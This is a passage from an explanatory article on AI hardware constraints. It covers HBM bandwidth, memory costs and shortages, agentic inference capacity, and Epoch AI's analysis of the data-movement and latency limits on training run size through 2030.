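The GB300 has only 2.4 times as much bandwidth, so bandwidth doesn't explain the difference either. Communication between chips explains part of it. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight. Memory capacity probably explains much of the rest. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 500 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for key-value caches. Eight B300s have about 1,800 GB left, or 13 times as much.

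Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports benchmark results that also show a large gap. Each GB300 served 57.5 agents at once, while each H200 served 1.4. That is a factor of 41, even though the H200 is the H100's better-equipped successor. The test was different, so this figure shouldn't be expected to match the factor of 25.

On November 18, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The compute figure agrees well with *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), which found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

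A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would therefore have understated one year's growth in agentic capacity by a factor of about 1.8. At the same rates, the error would reach 5.5-fold over three years, but extrapolating that far is risky because the GB300's advantage comes in large part from large racks and much more memory per chip, and the industry can only switch from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 once. The 4.6-fold figure also applies only to agents. FLOP/s is still the better guide for training, which uses each weight on many tokens at a time.

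### Cost and scarcity

The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has stayed level since the H100 partly because chip designers have spent more on memory. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the parts in each AI chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and multiplied it by the number of chips made. HBM's share of the total cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share of the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13 to 14%.

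These shares are uncertain because suppliers don't publish their contract prices. Varying only the cost of HBM gives ranges of 48 to 56% for the earlier date and 60 to 67% for the later one, so the rise looks real. The ranges overlap only if the cost of HBM is at one extreme and the costs of all other components are at the opposite extreme.

Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Much of the additional HBM spending went to putting more memory on each chip. A B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on an H200.

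HBM also limited how many chips the industry could make. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM ran short as packaging capacity expanded. In the second half of 2025, the four American designers bought nearly all of the world's HBM supply, so they could get little more by outbidding other buyers. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic manufacturing capacity and could have outbid phone and PC makers for more. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM.

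Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and Patel and Singh cite the same forecast from the International Energy Agency. Advanced logic capacity may also become a constraint, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to a newer manufacturing process and AI chips will take a larger share of that capacity.

HBM production is hard to expand partly because HBM uses so much silicon. By Micron's figures, it needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, for the same capacity. An HBM4 die has 256 banks (sections of memory that can work in parallel), compared with 32 in a DDR5 die, and their wiring takes up space. An HBM3E die supplies 256 gigabytes per second and a DDR5 die about 8, so the gain in bandwidth is much larger than the loss in area. Sreeramaneni said that the area penalty grows with each generation and that Micron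 could reduce it only by giving up performance. In a package with two GPU dies, about 90% of the silicon is already memory.

Each wafer a manufacturer moves to HBM removes about three times as much conventional DRAM from the market as it adds in HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. HBM still sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5, so memory makers have a strong incentive to keep switching.

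### Hardware remedies

The most direct remedy is better HBM. Faster pins and more connections raise its bandwidth, and taller stacks raise its capacity, but the stacks are nearing their maximum height. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reports a talk by Jaesik Lee, who runs package engineering at SK hynix's American arm. A stack can't be thicker than 775 microns, the thickness of the logic wafer, because a taller one would stick up above the processor and obstruct the cooling plate. Fitting 16 layers instead of 12 means thinning each die to about 50 microns and halving the gaps between them.

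This makes heat harder to remove. With thinner dies, oxide, which conducts heat poorly, makes up more of the stack, while data rates per pin have risen from 1 gigabit per second in early HBM to 8 in HBM4. SK hynix has developed a cooling structure for its stacks but can't add it to any generation already in design. Hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of neighboring dies directly, closing the gaps between them, won't be ready before HBM5. The industry is also discussing raising the height limit for 20-layer stacks to between 825 and 900 microns.

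Epoch AI's bandwidth total leaves out SRAM-based chips such as Groq's because they don't use HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the memory bandwidth of one Groq chip at 150 TB/s, about 19 times that of a B200. If such chips become common, the total will be a worse guide to the world's AI capacity.

The limit of these chips is memory capacity. The WSE-3 from Cerebras, a processor as large as a whole wafer, has 44 GB of SRAM. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* points out that this holds an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits but not the 70-billion-parameter version, which needs 140 GB. A trillion-parameter model would need 12 of these wafers to hold its weights even at 4 bits, and key-value caches would take more memory.

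Key-value caches can also move to cheaper storage. WEKA, which sells such storage, and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300s, using recorded coding sessions from AI agents. Nexithon Technologies reports that with only HBM, the server ran out of room for old caches, so 60% of its prompt processing went to text it had already processed. With a shared pool of flash storage to hold the caches, it generated 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. Flash is far too slow to replace HBM for the reads that every new token requires, but it lets a server restore the cache of an agent that has been waiting for a tool.

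A more radical approach is to do some of the arithmetic inside the memory, mainly to save energy. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM, against a few picojoules for one operation on the processor. The figures come from an old manufacturing process, but the gap is several hundredfold and would still be large if newer figures narrowed it considerably. Memory that can multiply and add sends back a short result instead of a long stream of weights or cached keys. Patel and Singh consider computing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, though they expect it to work alongside GPUs, which are already good at processing long prompts.

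## Could data movement stop training runs from growing?

Data movement probably won't stop training runs from growing before 2030, but it could make the largest ones less efficient. The main evidence is a theoretical paper, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which calculates how large a three-month run could get before moving data took up too much of the time. Testing this limit directly would need millions of GPUs, so the paper uses formulas and a simulator that searches for the fastest way to arrange each run.

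Epoch AI found that on H100s, utilization (the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses) starts to fall at about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. At about 2×10³¹ FLOP, training runs hit what Epoch AI calls the latency wall, beyond which they cannot finish in time with any number of chips.

### Splitting a run across chips

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the chips process one batch of tokens and update the model's parameters once. There are four ways to divide this work:

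- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups combine their proposed changes once per step.
- Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into blocks and gives each chip one block. The chips have to combine partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like an assembly line. To keep the whole line busy, developers cut the batch into many small pieces.
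- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chip that holds its expert.

Large runs combine several ways of splitting the work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B split its training across 4,096 GPUs, 64 ways by data, 8 by pipeline and 8 by tensor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU still multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 block of weights by 2,048 tokens at a time, which is large enough for the multiplication to be compute-bound.

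Larger training runs need to split the work of each step more finely among chips. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with twice the parameters then needs twice the tokens and four times the arithmetic, so it needs four times the chips to finish in the same time. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip does half as much per step.

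Splitting the work into small pieces is inefficient because smaller matrices have a lower arithmetic intensity. If eight times as many chips share the same work, the width of each chip's matrices halves, and so does the arithmetic intensity. The ratio of arithmetic to traffic between chips also halves. The chips also send more messages, each with its own delay.

A larger batch would give every chip more to do, but this works only up to the critical batch size. Each step estimates the best change to the model from a sample of text, and once the estimate is precise enough, more text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues (2018) proposed the approximation

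$$\text{progress per step} = \frac{\text{maximum progress}}{1 + b_{crit}/b}$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $b_{crit}$ the critical batch size. Going from $b_{crit}$ to twice that size doubles the cost of a step but raises its progress only from a half to two thirds of the maximum.

### When utilization starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated servers of eight GPUs each, called nodes. Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join the GPUs inside a node, and a slower InfiniBand network joins the nodes. The table shows how large a three-month run can get before utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

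| GPU | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3×10²⁷ | 2×10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3×10²⁸ | 2×10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2×10²⁸ | 7×10²⁸ |

The H100 does worse than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed grew more than its connections did. The paper's formula for dense models shows how much this matters:

$$T = \frac{1}{960}\left(\frac{b}{L} \cdot \frac{C\,t}{d'^2\, b'}\right)^2$$

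Here $T$ is the size of the largest efficient run, in multiply-and-add pairs (2 FLOP each), $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is the arithmetic speed, and $t$ is the run's duration. The smallest job that keeps a chip busy is multiplying a $d' \times d'$ block of weights by $b'$ tokens.

The network determines $d'$. For each piece of the batch, the chip does $6d'^2b'$ multiply-and-add pairs and receives $8d'b'$ numbers from other chips. The two take equally long when $d' = 4C/(3B_{net})$, where $B_{net}$ is the network bandwidth. Memory determines $b'$. If the weights are in DRAM, the chip has to read and rewrite a running total for every weight each time it processes a piece of the batch, so it needs at least $b' = C/B_{mem}$ tokens per piece, where $B_{mem}$ is the memory bandwidth in each direction. Substituting both into the formula gives

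$$T \propto \frac{B_{net}^4 \cdot B_{mem}^2}{C^4}$$

Doubling memory bandwidth therefore quadruples the limit, while doubling network bandwidth raises it 16-fold, so the network matters more than HBM for very large training runs. Doubling arithmetic speed alone cuts the limit to one-sixteenth. The faster chip can still train at least as much, but more of its speed goes unused.

The formula roughly reproduces the drop from the A100 to the H100. In the paper's figures for whole nodes, arithmetic speed grew 3.2-fold, network bandwidth 2-fold and memory bandwidth 2.2-fold. Together, these changes lower the limit by about a quarter. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. For eight-chip B200 nodes, the limit would be about a fifth of the H100's if network bandwidth stayed the same, and more than three times the H100's if network bandwidth doubled.

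The result is also sensitive to errors because the formula raises some of its inputs to high powers. A 30% error in $d'$ changes the limit by almost a factor of three, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their formula only to within an order of magnitude or two. They also assume that chips never fail and that most communication overlaps with arithmetic, so real runs may do worse.

HBM bandwidth can stop being a constraint if enough chips share one copy of the model. The weights then fit in the chips' combined SRAM and don't have to be fetched from HBM for every piece of the batch. In Nvidia's H100 SuperPOD, which extends fast links across many nodes, the formula's bandwidth limit rises to 10³⁴ FLOP. Latency then becomes the tighter constraint, limiting efficient runs to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP.

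Passing the first limit makes a run more expensive but doesn't stop it. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would still do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work per second.

### The latency wall

Latency sets a harder limit because training steps must happen in sequence, as must the layers within each step. Suppose a model has $N$ parameters and trains on $20N$ tokens in batches of $B$ tokens. Training takes $20N/B$ steps, so each step can take at most $tB/(20N)$ if the run is to finish in time $t$.

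Each layer in the simplified model has two matrix multiplications. A step goes through all the layers forward to make predictions and then backward to work out the corrections, which makes $4L$ multiplications in sequence. If each takes at least $t_{latency}$, however small it is, then

$$4L \cdot t_{latency} \le \frac{tB}{20N} \quad\text{and so}\quad N \le \frac{t \cdot B}{80 \cdot L \cdot t_{latency}}$$

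Epoch AI assumes a 3-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained has about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch rounds to 400 trillion. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with $N$ parameters needs $120N^2$ FLOP, or about 2×10³¹ for this model. The run would have almost two billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each.

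The 9-microsecond figure is partly based on measurement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 running Nvidia's standard software took at least about 4.5 microseconds to finish a matrix multiplication, and they doubled this to allow for the network. A typical multiplication in current training runs takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, far above this floor.

The formula doesn't include memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed, so faster chips and better HBM wouldn't raise the limit. Cutting latency tenfold would raise it 100-fold, but Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

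### How much depends on batch size

Both limits rise with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. The simple calculations hold batch size and number of layers fixed because the two should grow at about the same rate. The simulation lets the critical batch size grow with the cube root of the number of parameters, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from McCandlish and colleagues' work and the Chinchilla law.

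Other estimates are much more favorable. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. For a run of 2×10²⁸ FLOP, their rule gives a batch of about 105 million tokens, compared with 27 million in Epoch AI's simulation. A fourfold larger batch by itself allows a 16-fold larger run before utilization falls, and larger runs then allow even larger batches. With this rule, utilization in the simulation falls at 3×10³⁰ FLOP.

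DeepSeek's researchers reported still faster growth, roughly with the cube root of training compute instead of the sixth root, which raises the limit to 3×10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla recommends. The limits from the three rules span five orders of magnitude, far more than any likely change in hardware would shift the limit.

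The number of layers is just as uncertain. In the simulation, depth grows with about the 0.27 power of the number of parameters, as it did in the models trained by Hoffmann and colleagues. They never tested whether that was the best choice. A wider model with half the layers would raise both limits fourfold, if it learned equally well.

Extra training data, by contrast, lowers the latency wall. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Such a model needs more training steps for the same compute. At 200 tokens per parameter, the wall would be ten times lower, at about 2×10³⁰ FLOP.

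### Better networks and less communication

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better connections. The table gives the size at which utilization starts to fall:

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 nodes | 2×10²⁸ | 7×10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1×10²⁹ | 7×10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all chips | 4×10²⁹ | 7×10²⁹ |
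| Both | 5×10³¹ | 1×10³² |
| Low latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9×10³¹ | 6×10³² |

For dense models, lower latency alone gives a 5-fold gain, using NVLink everywhere gives a 20-fold gain, and the two together give a 2,500-fold gain. The paper's conclusion says that better interconnects might extend efficient training by "at most two orders of magnitude", which is hard to reconcile with its own table. But the combined case is very optimistic. A tenfold cut in latency would make the delay between chips only a few times longer than an ordinary memory access, and the authors think this may be the most that current technology allows.

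The industry has moved part of the way toward NVLink everywhere, with racks that join 72 chips instead of 8. The bandwidth formula treats such a group as one big chip. A group nine times as large has nine times the arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and outside network bandwidth, which raises the limit 81-fold. The real gain would be smaller. In the simulation, the limit rises only 20-fold even when NVLink joins every H100, so the links inside the group would become the bottleneck before the limit rose 81-fold.

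Nvidia, which sells these racks, reports that developers of the most advanced models have converged on mixture-of-experts designs, and that communication increasingly determines how well their training scales. These designs do less arithmetic per token, which leaves less computation to overlap with communication. The right-hand column of the table is therefore probably the more relevant one today. That column depends on another weakly supported assumption, that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts.

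Long distances matter little at present. In another test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across data centers in Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. Utilization was 49%, compared with 51% at a single site, even though a message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. That delay has little effect when the sites communicate rarely and each step is long. Training across such distances wouldn't work near the latency wall, where a whole step lasts 4.3 milliseconds.

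Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces the attempts that succeed, changes the problem more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek R1 learned from trillions of tokens of its own text, starting from only tens of millions of tokens of human data. Generating text doesn't update the model, so many groups of chips can do it at once, even in different data centers. A run can therefore use a lot of compute without pushing its update steps toward either limit.

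Training a model on its own attempts at tasks depends more on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because generation is usually memory-bound. Generation speed also limits how many rounds of training can run in sequence. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes, so fewer than 8,000 rounds fit into three months. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

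### How close are today's runs?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach the limit of 2×10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, but its own numbers imply closer to four. The largest known run at the time used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit was 400 times as large. At 4- to 5-fold growth a year, runs would reach it in 3.7 to 4.3 years, or late 2028. Three years fits a 100-fold gap, which is the figure given elsewhere in the article.

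The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data from the second half of 2026 is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had already reached 4.6×10²⁶, according to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to be larger, since Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for its training. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, roughly estimates 1.3×10²⁷ for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

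If the largest run is now about 10²⁷ FLOP, runs have grown 20-fold in two years, or about 4.5-fold a year, which matches the old trend. At that rate, they would grow another 20-fold and reach the H100 limit in late 2028. Even at peak 16-bit speed, a three-month run of that size would need about 2.6 million H100s, while the largest data center Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000.

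Developers may not want to keep increasing the size of training runs at this rate. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though one reply points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies have put a lot of compute into experiments and more efficient methods, and that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models.

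Growth could also slow for lack of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the top companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and warns of slower growth after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

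Both limits also rise with the square of the run's length. *AI in 2030* cites reports that training of the most advanced models has settled at around two months. A run of that length would lower the limits to about 9×10²⁷ and 9×10³⁰ FLOP, while a six-month run would raise them to about 8×10²⁸ and 8×10³¹ FLOP.

### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) came out a few months before the data movement paper. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

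| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible, and that power would be the first limit on their size and chip production the second. It called the latency wall a distant constraint. Its estimate of that wall assumed longer runs and larger batches than the later paper, but also longer delays (up to 400 microseconds per layer instead of 36), and the two results are broadly similar.

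*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates the trend in training compute to 10²⁹ FLOP. It lists latency as a possible bottleneck alongside investment, data, power and chip production, and finds that none of them is clearly an obstacle.

Both projected runs are at least 100 times smaller than the latency wall. But they are 10 and 5 times larger than the size at which utilization starts to fall for dense models on H100s. The 2024 article doesn't include this limit among its four constraints. The projections conflict with it less than these figures suggest, because the limit is for eight-chip H100 nodes, which developers won't be using in 2030. Either connecting all chips with NVLink or using the batch sizes that Zhang and colleagues found would alone raise the limit above both projections.

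Inefficient data movement would make a power shortage worse. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts could supply about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, enough for a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilization. If waiting for data cut utilization to 15%, the same power and chips would produce a run only half as large in the same time.
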